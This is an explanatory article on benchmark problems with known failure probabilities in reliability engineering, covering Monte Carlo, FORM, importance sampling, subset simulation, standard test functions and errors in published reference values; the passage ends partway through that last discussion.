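# Benchmark problems with known failure probabilities in reliability engineering and rare-event simulation

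## What is a benchmark with a known failure probability?

A benchmark problem with a known failure probability is a small mathematical model of a system that can fail, published with the probability that it will fail. Reliability engineers, who estimate how likely a bridge, a dam or an aircraft part is to fail, use such problems to test their methods. Researchers in rare-event simulation, the branch of applied probability that estimates very small probabilities by random sampling, use them too. The tester runs a method on the model without using the published probability, then compares the method's estimate with it.

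Such problems are needed because nobody can compare an estimate with the true probability in real applications. Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, list lost packets in telecommunication networks, collisions between aircraft, particles passing through a nuclear shield and the ruin of an insurance company, and they put many of the probabilities of interest between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ or lower. The models are usually too large for a formula or a numerical solution, which leaves simulation as the only tool. An engineer trusts a simulated probability of 10⁻⁹ largely because the same method gave the right answer on a problem where the answer was known.

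### The parts of the problem

Every such problem has an input distribution, which describes the uncertain quantities in the system, such as loads, material strengths or component lifetimes. A limit-state function g takes one draw of these inputs and gives a number that is positive if the system survives and zero or negative if it fails. The failure event is the set of inputs with g ≤ 0, and the failure probability p is the chance that a draw from the input distribution lands in that set. *Reliability analysis examples* (2018), from the Engineering Risk Analysis Group at the Technical University of Munich, expresses p as the integral of the input density over the failure set. One limit-state function can cover several ways of failing. For example, if a structure collapses as soon as any member breaks, g is the smallest of the members' limit-state functions.

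Engineers often restate the failure probability p as a reliability index, β = −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A failure probability of 10⁻³ corresponds to β = 3.09, and 10⁻⁶ to β = 4.75. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) treats p and β as the main output of a reliability analysis.

A steel rod will serve as the example for everything that follows. Its strength follows a normal distribution with mean 100 kilonewtons (kN) and standard deviation 8. The load on it is independent and also normal, with mean 52.47 kN and standard deviation 6. The limit-state function is the margin, strength minus load, which is again normal, with mean 47.53 and standard deviation √(8² + 6²) = 10. The rod therefore fails when the margin falls 4.753 standard deviations below its mean, and p = Φ(−4.753) = 10⁻⁶. (The figures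 for the rod, here and below, are the author's own arithmetic.)

### Crude Monte Carlo and its error

Suppose the formula were not available. The obvious course is crude Monte Carlo: draw n independent pairs of strength and load, and count the share that fail. Each draw scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a single score has variance p(1−p) and the average of n scores has variance p(1−p)/n. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p:

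relative error = √((1−p)/(np))

(Some papers use the name for the square of this quantity.) Setting it to 10% with p = 10⁻⁶ gives n = (1−p)/(0.01p), which is almost exactly 10⁸. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so a 10% error requires about 100 expected failures, or 100 million draws when the failure probability is one in a million. Those draws take a few seconds of computing for the rod, but more than three years for a structural model that runs for one second per draw.

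With too few draws, the method is misleading as well as imprecise. A hundred thousand draws of the rod will contain no failures about 90% of the time, and Rubino and Tuffin point out that the textbook confidence interval is then (0, 0), an estimate of zero with an error of zero. If one failure does turn up, the estimate is ten times too high. The simulation researcher Pierre L'Ecuyer's minimum standard is that a method should beat the trivial estimator that always returns zero. That estimator has a relative error of exactly 100% and needs no draws, and crude Monte Carlo needs roughly 1/p draws before it does better.

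It still has the major advantage that its accuracy does not depend on the number of inputs or on the shape of the failure region, however irregular, as Beck and Zuev (2015) stress in *Rare Event Simulation*. The formula above contains only p and n. The accuracy of every faster method depends to some extent on the number of inputs or the shape of the region.

### FORM, importance sampling and splitting

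The first-order reliability method (FORM) uses no random sampling. It transforms the inputs to independent standard normal variables, so that the origin represents average conditions and probability density falls with distance from it. It then searches for the design point, which is the failure point nearest the origin and also the most likely one, and replaces the true failure boundary with the plane that touches it there. The FORM estimate is the probability beyond that plane, which is Φ(−β) in any number of dimensions, where β is the plane's distance from the origin. For the rod, the design point has a strength 3.80 standard deviations below average and a load 2.85 above, so that both equal 69.58 kN, and β = √(3.80² + 2.85²) = 4.75. FORM is exact here because the rod's boundary is a plane. On a curved boundary it gives an approximation with no error bar. A second-order version, SORM, fits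 a curved surface instead. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) traces FORM to Hasofer and Lind in 1974 and Rackwitz and Fiessler in 1978. The method remains in wide use because searching for one point takes so few evaluations of g.

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, under which failure is common. The analyst weights each failing draw by its likelihood ratio L, the density of that draw under the original distribution divided by its density under q, and counts each surviving draw as zero. The average is an unbiased estimate of p, meaning its expectation is exactly p, for any q that can produce every failure the original distribution can. For the rod, a natural q moves both means to the design point, 69.58 kN, and keeps the standard deviations unchanged. About half the draws then fail. A draw exactly on the boundary has weight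 exp(−β²/2), or 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, draws deeper in the failure region have smaller weights, and the average over all draws comes to 10⁻⁶. The variance of one weighted draw is 5.4p², so 540 draws give the 10% error that required a hundred million draws with crude Monte Carlo.

According to Beck and Zuev, the best q is the original distribution restricted to the failure region. Every weight then equals p, so one draw is enough to find p exactly. But this q is not usable in practice, because writing down its density requires dividing by p, the quantity the simulation is meant to estimate.

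Multilevel splitting defines a series of increasingly rare events, each containing the next and ending with failure. It writes p as the probability of the first event, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down to failure. For the rod, the events can be that the margin is below 34.7, 24.3, 16.6, 10.3, 4.9 and finally 0 kN. The first has probability one tenth, and each later event has probability one tenth given the one before, so p is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. A probability of one tenth is easy to estimate, but it is harder to get draws that already satisfy the previous condition. The method does this by copying the successful draws from one level and varying the copies to populate the next. In the version engineers call subset simulation, the copies are varied by a random walk confined to the current level. If the n draws at each level were independent, each factor would have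 a relative variance of 9/n and the product about 54/n, so 10% error would take 5,400 draws per level, or 32,400 altogether. More are needed because the copies resemble the originals. Beck and Zuev's error formula for subset simulation, which allows for this resemblance, gives about 130,000 draws, and they estimate that crude Monte Carlo needs about 800 times as many at this probability.

Importance sampling performs far better than splitting on the rod problem, but the comparison favors it because it started from a known design point. Splitting needed only a limit-state function that decreases steadily toward failure. *Monte Carlo and variance reduction methods for structural reliability analysis* (Song and Kawai, 2023) surveys the many related methods that structural engineers have developed over several decades.

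### Efficiency as the event gets rarer

Numbers like 540 and 32,400 apply to only one rod. Cancela, Rubino and Tuffin recall that the first papers in rare-event simulation compared methods in this way, multiplying variance by computing time over a set of test systems. They object that such results are hard to extrapolate to other systems. Theorists instead studied how an estimator behaves as the probability goes to zero, and developed two criteria.

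An estimator has bounded relative error if its relative error, for a fixed number of samples, stays below some constant however rare the event becomes. The number of draws for 10% accuracy then never exceeds a fixed ceiling. Logarithmic efficiency asks for less. Write Z for the outcome of a single weighted draw, so that its mean is p. The requirement is that

ln E[Z²] / ln p → 2 as p → 0

A variance cannot be negative, so E[Z²] is at least p² and the ratio cannot exceed 2. For crude Monte Carlo, Z² equals Z, so E[Z²] = p and the ratio is 1. A limit of 2 means that the second moment shrinks at the same exponential rate as p², so the number of draws needed may still grow, but more slowly than any fixed power of 1/p.

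The rod shows the difference. Let the average margin increase, so that failure becomes rarer, and let the sampler follow the design point outwards. The ratio E[Z²]/p² then grows roughly in proportion to β. That is very slow compared with 1/p, so the sampler is logarithmically efficient, but it has no ceiling, so the sampler does not have bounded relative error. The practical loss is slight:

| Draws for 10% relative error | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻¹² |
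|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| Splitting, independent draws, levels of one tenth | 32,400 | 129,600 |
| Importance sampling centred on the design point | 540 | 810 |

Both criteria describe a family of problems in which the event becomes increasingly rare. *A General Framework for Importance Sampling with Markov Random Walks* (2023) states that logarithmic efficiency makes sense only when the probability tends to zero. A single rod with p = 10⁻⁶ has no such limit, so we can't ask whether a method is efficient for it until we specify how the rod becomes safer, such as through higher average strength, less scatter, or both. Different choices give different families that include the same rod, and a theorem about one of them doesn't tell us how many draws this rod needs. Researchers use benchmarks alongside theorems because a benchmark provides that number for one problem,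 but not the method's behaviour in the limit.

### Why the error bar is not enough

Each of these simulations provides an estimate of its own error, because the sample variance of the weights, divided by n, estimates the variance of the result. A reader may therefore ask why anyone also needs a known answer.

Suppose the rod is a mechanical fuse, meant to break under overload. The designer then also counts a margin above 90.4 kN as a failure, because the fuse would hold when it should break. If m is the margin, the limit-state function is g = min(m, 90.4 − m). This second failure mode has probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, which raises p to 10⁻⁵. An analyst who has overlooked it runs the importance sampler as before, centred on 69.58 kN. After 540 draws, the estimate is about 10⁻⁶, give or take 10%. This is a tenth of the true probability, but the output shows no sign of the error.

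The estimator is still unbiased. Each draw has a chance of about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ of landing in the overlooked region. If one did, its weight would exceed 5 × 10¹³, and the estimated probability would jump to something like 10¹¹. Averaged over all possible runs, these absurd estimates exactly make up the shortfall, but they will never occur in practice. The true variance is so large that 10% accuracy would take about 4 × 10²¹ draws, far more than crude Monte Carlo needs, but the sample variance reflects only the draws that the analyst has.

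Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove the general version in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. They consider a standard normal variable, where values above γ or below −kγ count as failures, with k between 0 and 3, and a sampler centred on γ. If the number of draws grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone, and the empirical relative error stays small. The shortfall can be larger with more regions. For a symmetric union of four half-spaces, *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) finds that the estimate from a sampler aimed at one of them settles at a quarter of the true value, again with a small reported error.

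This problem is not limited to symmetrical examples. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) shows that when the sample is too small for a badly chosen q, either no draw fails and the estimate is zero, or the estimate approaches the probability of some smaller event contained in the failure event. The paper also shows that the required sample size is roughly the exponential of the relative entropy, a measure of mismatch, between q and the original distribution restricted to failure. An analyst who has missed part of the failure region cannot calculate this size.

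Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that the field worries too much about missed regions, since many of them contain almost no probability. In one of their examples, the event is that a sum of m independent variables lands far out in either tail. The less likely tail holds 0.8% of the event's probability at m = 10 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of it at m = 100, and none of ten million draws from a sampler aimed at the more likely tail fell into the less likely one. Such a sampler gives good answers, but its theoretical variance is so large that it fails the test of logarithmic efficiency. They propose judging an estimator by the chance that it lands close to p with a moderate number of draws, as a complement to the older criteria where finding every region is infeasible.

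The fuse example supports them up to a point. If the fuse's upper limit is raised from 90.4 to 142.6 kN, the second way of failing has a probability of about 10⁻²¹, which is negligible compared with 10⁻⁶. By the variance criterion, the sampler would need over 10¹⁷ draws for 10% accuracy, but 540 are enough, so missing a region can be harmless. However, the same sampler gives the analyst the same draws, weights and error bar for both fuses, even though the estimate is right for the modified fuse and too low by a factor of ten for the original. The two cases differ in the failure probability of a part of the input space where no draw has landed, so only someone who knows the answer from another method can tell which case it is.

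### Where the known answers come from

The best way to know a failure probability is to have a formula for it. The rod belongs to a class of problems in which g is linear in independent normal variables, and the failure probability is Φ(−β) for any number of variables. A tester can therefore set p to any value and independently change the dimension, say from two to a thousand. Sums of exponential variables also have a closed form, through the gamma distribution. However, problems with formulas tend to be geometrically simple.

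When there is no formula for the failure probability, it may still be possible to compute it numerically. With two or three inputs, one can integrate the density over the failure region on a fine grid. For a system that moves at random among a modest number of states, one can solve the equations for the failure probability directly. Both methods are limited to small problems. Rubino and Tuffin give the error of the trapezoidal rule with n function evaluations as shrinking like n^(−2/d) in d dimensions, against n^(−1/2) for random sampling in any dimension, so the grid converges more slowly than random sampling beyond four inputs. The equations also become unmanageable as the number of states grows.

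The remaining option is a very long simulation, normally by crude Monte Carlo, which *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) describes as the reference estimator in structural reliability. Crude Monte Carlo draws from the original distribution, so it cannot systematically avoid a region that matters, as other methods can, and its error bar is trustworthy once it has produced some hundreds of failures. Its answer is still an estimate. For a system with four ways of failing, the Munich group gives a reference probability of 2.26 × 10⁻³ from a million draws. By the error formula, that figure has a relative error of 2.1% (author's arithmetic), so it is too imprecise to rank two methods whose answers differ by less than a couple of per cent. The same precision at p = 10⁻⁶ would take more than two billion draws.

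## Which test functions does structural reliability use, and what does each one test?

Structural engineers test their methods mostly on short formulas, each with some feature that makes the failure probability hard to compute. These formulas take almost no time to evaluate. *Check reliability problems reference probabilities*, from the open-source uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, reports five-minute runs of crude Monte Carlo on 26 such problems, most with more than a billion draws. The method under test is allowed far fewer evaluations, as it would be with a real structure.

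Many of the functions have an RP number, for "reliability problem", from rprepo's *Reliability problems*, an online collection begun at the Dutch research organisation TNO. A companion page, OpenTURNS's *Benchmark the reliability solvers on the problems*, compares five methods on the 26 problems with 10,000 draws each, or 10,000 per level for subset simulation. Unless another source is named, the results below come from that run. The FORM results are the most instructive, because FORM assumes a single flat boundary and most of these functions break that assumption in a different way. (Design points, distances and the breakdowns of probabilities below are the author's own arithmetic.)

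### A flat boundary in any number of dimensions

The simplest function is a plane:

g = β√n − (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)

The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and g is linear in them, as with the rod, so the failure probability is Φ(−β) for every n. At the design point, every input equals β/√n. If a method gets worse as n grows while β stays fixed, the increase in dimension is the only cause.

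RP107 has n = 10 and β = 5, which gives a failure probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and FORM is exact. *An Adaptive Directional Importance Sampling method for structural reliability* (Grooteman, 2011) used β = 3 and up to 50 inputs. The failure probability stayed at 0.00135, but the number of evaluations Grooteman's method needed rose linearly with n.

The plane can also reveal a weakness of importance sampling that doesn't show up in two-dimensional problems. With β = 5, a sampler centred on the design point needs about 570 draws for a 10% relative error, whatever n is. But if its standard deviations are 1.1 instead of 1, every direction that has no influence on failure multiplies the second moment of the weights by 1.015. The combined effect is negligible for two inputs, but it is a factor of 4.5 for a hundred and four million for a thousand. In *Important sampling in high dimensions*, Au and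 Beck warn of a fundamental problem with importance sampling when there are many uncertain parameters, and this is one form of it.

A linear function can have a curved failure boundary after its inputs are transformed. RP8, for example, is a linear function of six lognormal inputs, and FORM underestimates its failure probability by 16%.

### Curvature that adds up

RP22 tests how a slightly curved failure boundary affects FORM, and with two inputs the effect is small. The function is g = 2.5 − (X₁ + X₂)/√2 + 0.1(X₁ − X₂)², again with standard normal inputs. Its boundary touches FORM's flat approximation at distance 2.5 from the origin and curves away from the origin on both sides. FORM gives Φ(−2.5) = 6.2 × 10⁻³, about 50% higher than the true value of 4.2 × 10⁻³. SORM, which accounts for the curvature, gives 4.4 × 10⁻³.

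RP54 has the same kind of bend in many directions at once:

g = X₁ + X₂ + … + X₂₀ − 8.951

Each input is exponential with mean 1. The total averages 20, and the system fails if it is 8.951 or less. A sum of 20 such variables follows a gamma distribution with shape 20, so the failure probability is the gamma distribution function at 8.951, which is 9.91 × 10⁻⁴. (The repository lists 9.98 × 10⁻⁴.)

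FORM gives 0.0556, which is 56 times the true probability. All 20 inputs play the same role, so at the design point each equals 8.951/20 = 0.448. An exponential variable falls below 0.448 with probability 0.361, which corresponds to a standard normal value of −0.356. With twenty coordinates of −0.356, the design point lies 0.356 × √20 = 1.593 from the origin, so the FORM estimate is Φ(−1.593) = 0.0556.

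The boundary is flat in the original variables, but transforming them to normal variables bends it away from the origin in all 19 directions along the surface. SORM's correction reduces the estimate by about 13% for each direction, or by a factor of 16 overall, to 3.6 × 10⁻³, which is still 3.6 times the true value. An importance sampler centred on the same design point gives 1.02 × 10⁻³, so the error came from replacing the curved boundary with a plane rather than from the choice of point.

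### Several ways to fail

The four-branch function is probably the best-known test in the field. It describes a series system, one that fails as soon as any of its components fails, and it has two standard normal inputs. With c as an adjustable constant, g is the smallest of four expressions:

- 3 + 0.1(X₁ − X₂)² − (X₁ + X₂)/√2
- 3 + 0.1(X₁ − X₂)² + (X₁ + X₂)/√2
- X₁ − X₂ + c
- X₂ − X₁ + c

Two curved boundaries lie on opposite sides of the origin at distance 3, and two flat boundaries lie on the other two sides at distance c/√2. In the original version c is 3.5√2, also written 7/√2, so the flat boundaries are at distance 3.5. The four regions barely overlap, so their probabilities can be added. Each curved region contributes 8.79 × 10⁻⁴ and each flat one Φ(−3.5) = 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 2.22 × 10⁻³.

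This breakdown shows which region a method has found. The *Four-branch Function* page of UQTestFuns, a Python library of test functions, lists results from the engineer P.H. Waarts's 2000 thesis. His FORM estimate was 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, exactly the probability of one flat region. FORM missed three of the four regions, including both of the nearest ones, and its estimate was a tenth of the true probability. His SORM estimate, 8.74 × 10⁻⁴, is close to the probability of one curved region.

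A common variant sets c to 6/√2, which moves the flat boundaries in to a distance of 3 and raises the failure probability to 4.46 × 10⁻³. UQTestFuns uses this value of c by default and credits it to Schueremans and Van Gemert (2005). Grooteman made a similar change to get four design points of equal importance. The failure probabilities of the two variants differ by a factor of two, so a result for "the four-branch function" is hard to interpret unless the paper gives c.

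In the OpenTURNS run, FORM and the importance sampler that depends on its design point both returned a failure probability of zero for the four-branch function. *OTBENCHMARK* (Fekhari, Baudin and colleagues, 2021) attributes such zeros to searches that did not converge. A likely cause here is that the search began at the origin, where the two curved branches have equal values and opposite slopes. FORM also returned zero for RP75, g = 3 − X₁X₂, whose slope at the origin is zero in every direction.

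RP89 is more dangerous. It has two standard normal inputs, and g is the smaller of 8 − X₁² − X₂ and 6 − X₁/5 − X₂. The failure probability is about 5.4 × 10⁻³, but FORM gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, which is too low by a factor of 2.7 million. The second expression is smaller at the origin (6 against 8), so FORM's search follows it to a boundary point at distance 5.9 and stops. The search misses the curved boundary, which comes within 2.8 of the origin. Importance sampling centred on FORM's point gave 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, and Fekhari and colleagues got 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ from the same method in a separate run. Both estimates are too low by a factor of at least 60, but they are fairly close, so repeating the calculation would have wrongly reassured the analyst.

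Missing a failure region matters less if it is close to the one found. RP33 has three standard normal inputs, and g is the smaller of 3√3 − X₁ − X₂ − X₃ and 3 − X₃, which gives two planes, both at distance 3 from the origin. FORM counts only one plane and gives 1.35 × 10⁻³, while the true value is 2.57 × 10⁻³. The importance sampler still gives 2.58 × 10⁻³, because the two design points are only 2.8 apart and draws centred on one often land in the other's region. Subset simulation, which needs no design point, came within 20% of the reference on RP33, RP89 and the four-branch function.

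The Engineering Risk Analysis Group has a problem in which failure means being outside a circle of radius 5.26. Every point on the circle is equally close to the origin, so there are infinitely many design points. The failure probability is 10⁻⁶, but approximating the circle by any tangent line gives 7 × 10⁻⁸. An extra parameter changes the slope of g inside and outside the circle but doesn't move the circle, so the tester can make the search harder without changing the failure probability.

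### A wavy boundary

RP53 puts a sine wave into the limit-state function:

g = sin(5X₁/2) + 2 − (X₁² + 4)(X₂ − 1)/20

Both inputs are normal with standard deviation 1, and their means are 1.5 for X₁ and 2.5 for X₂. The failure probability is 3.13 × 10⁻². The boundary g = 0 is a curve above the X₁ axis, and points above the curve fail. The curve drops to X₂ = 3.6 near X₁ = 1.9, and rises to 14.6 at X₁ = 0.6 and 5.3 at X₁ = 3.1. The failures near the mean therefore lie in a narrow region with safe regions on both sides.

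FORM finds the bottom of the valley, only 1.19 standard deviations from the mean, and treats everything beyond the tangent plane there as failure. That region includes much of both ridges, so the estimate of 0.118 is nearly four times too high. SORM fits a curve to the valley floor and gives 0.030, which is close because most of the failure probability is in that one valley. Other valleys further out, such as one near X₁ = 4.4, contribute little.

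Grooteman's first test problem tests whether a method relies too heavily on local slopes. It adds a noise term, 0.001 times the sum of sin(100xᵢ), to a linear function of six inputs. The linear part has slopes between 1 and 5 in size. The noise changes the slope in each direction by up to 0.1, which can disturb a search, but it changes g by at most 0.006, which is too little to matter for the probability.

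### A hundred dimensions and a failing origin

In all the problems so far, the system survives at the origin, where every input has its average or median value. RP63 has 100 independent standard normal inputs, and there the origin fails:

g = 0.1(X₂² + X₃² + … + X₁₀₀²) − X₁ − 4.5

At the origin all the squares are zero, so g = −4.5, which counts as failure. The failure probability is only 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, even though the density of the input distribution is highest at the origin.

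The reason is that almost no draws land near the origin. A draw's distance from the origin is the square root of the sum of all 100 squares, which is nearly always between 8 and 12. The density is greatest at the centre, but in 100 dimensions the volume at distance r grows faster than the density falls until r is about 10. Every point within 4.5 of the origin fails, and the chance that a draw lands there is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. The sum of the 99 squares, S, averages 99 because each square averages 1, and its standard deviation is √198, or about 14. A typical draw therefore has g ≈ 9.9 − 0 − 4.5 = 5.4, well inside the safe region.

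The system fails when X₁ ≥ 0.1S − 4.5, which requires an unusually large X₁, an unusually small S, or some of both. The most likely failures combine the two, with X₁ near 2.3 and S near 68, each a little over two standard deviations from its average. These points are about 8.6 from the origin, which is closer than most draws but still far from the centre.

The origin is itself a failure point, but FORM software looks for the nearest point on the failure boundary, where X₁ = 0.1S − 4.5. The squared distance from the origin to a boundary point is X₁² + S. This is 4.5² = 20.25 at S = 0, rises to 3.5² + 10 = 22.25 at S = 10, and keeps increasing with S. The nearest boundary point is therefore X₁ = −4.5 with every other input at zero. Because the origin is on the failing side, FORM counts the distance as negative and reports a failure probability of Φ(4.5) = 0.9999966, which is the figure OpenTURNS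 obtained.

An importance sampler centred at that point almost never draws a failure, because its centre has X₁ = −4.5 and failures usually have X₁ well above zero. Its chance of drawing one is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, more than ten million times smaller than under the original distribution. In an OpenTURNS run of 10,000 samples, none failed, so the estimate was zero. Subset simulation gave 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 265,000 draws for a 10% error.

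The distance to the nearest failure point is a poor guide to the failure probability whenever most of the probability lies much further out, which becomes common as the number of inputs grows. This can happen even when the origin is safe. In RP54, the origin is safe and the design point is 1.6 from it, but only about one draw in a million lands that close. FORM gives a failure probability of 5.6%, which looks plausible. The problem is easier to notice when the origin fails, because one evaluation of g there would expose it and a reported failure probability of 99.9997% would make any engineer check. That case is also unrealistic, since nobody builds a structure that fails under average conditions.

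### Finite-element problems

Engineers rarely have a formula for g and usually compute it with a finite-element model, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics for all of them together. The repository includes several problems whose functions are of this kind. They are too complex to write out, so the repository refers the user to computer code.

RP201 models a five-storey, three-span frame that fails if sideways loads push it too far. Its 21 random inputs are three loads, two material stiffnesses, and the areas and bending properties of eight types of member. Some are strongly correlated, since a thicker column is also harder to bend. The code handles these details internally, so it takes 21 independent standard normal inputs and returns one value of g at a time. The reference probability is 1.05 × 10⁻⁴.

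RP202 has 225 inputs and two limit-state functions. Its listed failure probability is 6.03 × 10⁻⁵, but the reliability index beside it implies a different value. According to the repository, the problem comes from *Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems*, a 2007 paper by Schuëller and Pradlwarter on systems with many random variables.

These problems combine several difficulties, so the cause of a wrong answer is harder to identify than on RP53 or RP54. They test whether a method works without access to the formula, when every evaluation takes real computing time. Those conditions also make their reference values harder to check. In two other problems, RP203 and RP301, the repository replaces the finite-element model with a fast approximation, so the known probability is that of the approximation and may differ from the original model's.

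### Where the functions come from

Many papers reuse these functions, and the source cited for a function is often not where it first appeared. The repository credits RP107 and RP54 to Engelund and Rackwitz (1993), *A benchmark study on importance sampling techniques in structural reliability*. The Munich group agrees about RP107, the plane, but traces RP54, the exponential sum, to papers by Hohenbichler and Rackwitz from 1983 and 1988. UQTestFuns traces the four-branch function to Katsuki and Frangopol (1994), while the Munich group and OpenTURNS's *FourBranchSerialSystemReliability* credit it to Waarts (2000), *Structural reliability using Finite Element Analysis*. Grooteman cites a third source, from 1997, for his version. He collected 14 problems from earlier work and noted that his references were not necessarily the first, but the repository now cites him as the source of six problems,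 including RP22 and RP33.

Four collections provide the functions as working code. The TNO repository has 29 problems assembled for a 2019 challenge, including two that the engineer Karl Breitung proposed as counterexamples. OTBenchmark, the package by Fekhari and colleagues, includes 23 of these, omits the six numerical models such as RP201, and adds three other problems, including the four-branch function. It scores each method by the number of correct digits and by correct digits per evaluation of g. UQTestFuns' *Test Functions for Reliability Analysis* lists 11 functions. TUM's *Reliability Analysis Tools* provides the Munich group's six examples and code for FORM, subset simulation and several kinds of importance sampling.

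Most problems in these collections have few inputs. Of OTBenchmark's 26 problems, 16 have two inputs and only RP54 and RP63 have more than ten. Only four of the 26 have a failure probability below one in a million. No function in UQTestFuns's list has more than eight inputs. Two-dimensional problems are popular partly because their failure regions can be drawn, but success on them does not show that a method can handle RP54 or RP63. Researchers still rely heavily on such sets. *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), for example, compares 39 strategies on 20 problems, with more than 12,000 solutions in all.

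The FORM estimates in the table below come from OpenTURNS, except for the four-branch estimate, which comes from Waarts, and the circle estimate, which the author calculated.

| Function | Inputs | Failure probability | FORM estimate | Difficulty tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane with β = 5 (RP107) | 10, or any number | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | Dimension alone |
| Curved boundary (RP22) | 2 | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻³ | Mild curvature |
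| Sum of exponentials (RP54) | 20 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.6 × 10⁻² | Curvature in many directions |
| Two planes (RP33) | 3 | 2.57 × 10⁻³ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | Two neighbouring failure regions |
| Parabola and line (RP89) | 2 | 5.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | A near boundary that the search misses |
| Four-branch, c = 3.5√2 | 2 | 2.22 × 10⁻³ | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | Four separate regions at two distances |
| Four-branch, c = 6/√2 | 2 | 4.46 × 10⁻³ | – | Four separate regions at equal distances |
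| Outside a circle | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | No single design point |
| Sine function (RP53) | 2 | 3.13 × 10⁻² | 0.118 | Wavy boundary |
| Quadratic (RP63) | 100 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999966 | Failing origin, with typical draws far from it |
| Five-storey frame (RP201) | 21 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | – | Finite-element model with correlated properties |
| Finite-element system (RP202) | 225 | 6.03 × 10⁻⁵ | – | Finite-element model with very many inputs |

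## How accurate are the published reference probabilities?

A benchmark can expose a wrong method only if its reference probability is right. The TNO repository is a good place to check this because it gives formulas for 23 of its 29 problems and is the source of most of OTBenchmark's references. According to rprepo, most of its failure probabilities come from numerical methods that converge to the exact solution, so repeating a calculation should produce at most a small difference in the second decimal.

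For 16 of the 23 problems, the listed probability is within 2% of the best value now available. The table shows the other seven, along with RP107, which is just inside that limit. (The recalculated values and percentages in this section are the author's own arithmetic unless another source is named.)

| Problem | Listed probability | Better value | Listed value is | Corrected in OTBenchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
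| RP31 | 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.23 × 10⁻³ | 18 times too low | Yes |
| RP14 | 7.52 × 10⁻³ | 7.71 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 times too high | Yes |
| RP25 | 6.14 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 times too low | Yes |
| RP55 | 0.360 | 0.560 | 36% too low | Yes |
| RP75 | 1.07 × 10⁻² | 9.82 × 10⁻³ | 9.0% too high | Yes |
| RP77 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.69 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7% too high | No |
| RP111 | 7.65 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.04 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8% too low | No |
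| RP107 | 2.92 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9% too high | No |

### Errors of a few per cent

RP107 is the plane with β = 5, so its failure probability is exactly Φ(−5) = 2.867 × 10⁻⁷. The listed value is 1.9% too high, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two methods. In OpenTURNS's five-method comparison, FORM returned the exact answer and importance sampling returned 2.929 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2.2% too high. Measured against the listed value, however, FORM is off by 1.8% and importance sampling by only 0.3%. By OTBenchmark's formula, FORM would have 1.7 correct digits and importance sampling 2.5.

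In RP75, g = 3 − X₁X₂, so the system fails when the product of two independent standard normal variables is at least 3. The product has density K₀(|z|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function that can be written as the integral of exp(−z cosh t) over t from 0 to infinity. Integrating the density from c upwards gives

P(X₁X₂ ≥ c) = (1/π) ∫₀^∞ exp(−c cosh t) / cosh t dt

For c = 3, the trapezoidal rule gives 0.009819 with only six values of t, spaced 0.5 apart, because the integrand falls so quickly. rprepo lists 0.0107. OpenTURNS's *ReliabilityProblem75* has the same function and inputs, so the difference doesn't come from two versions of the problem. A run of 1.6 billion draws by OpenTURNS gave 0.009818.

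RP111, one of Breitung's counterexamples, uses the same product, with g = 12.5 − |X₁X₂|, so its failure probability is twice the integral for c = 12.5, or 8.04 × 10⁻⁷. OTBenchmark still uses the repository's 7.65 × 10⁻⁷. OpenTURNS checked that value with 1.55 billion draws, but the 95% confidence interval, 7.41 to 8.29 × 10⁻⁷, includes both numbers.

The simulation check also did not reveal the error in RP77. This problem has three normal inputs, and its limit-state function changes form when X₃ passes 5. Integrating over X₃ gives a failure probability of 2.69 × 10⁻⁷. The listed value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ equals Φ(−5) to three digits, and the listed reliability index is 5.00, so someone may have calculated the probability from the rounded index.

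### Errors of a factor of seven or more

RP31 has g = 2 − X₂ + (4X₁)⁴, with standard normal inputs. If X₁ = x, the system fails with probability Φ(−2 − 256x⁴), and averaging this over x gives 3.23 × 10⁻³. The repository lists 1.80 × 10⁻⁴, which is 18 times smaller. Changing the constant in g from 2 to 3 gives 1.78 × 10⁻⁴, very close to the listed value, so the formula and the probability probably come from different versions of the problem.

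In RP25, g is the larger of X₁² − 8X₂ + 16 and −16X₁ + X₂ + 32, so failure requires both expressions to be zero or negative. A one-dimensional integral gives a failure probability of 4.15 × 10⁻⁵ for standard normal inputs. The listed value is 6.14 × 10⁻⁶, and the reason for the difference is not obvious.

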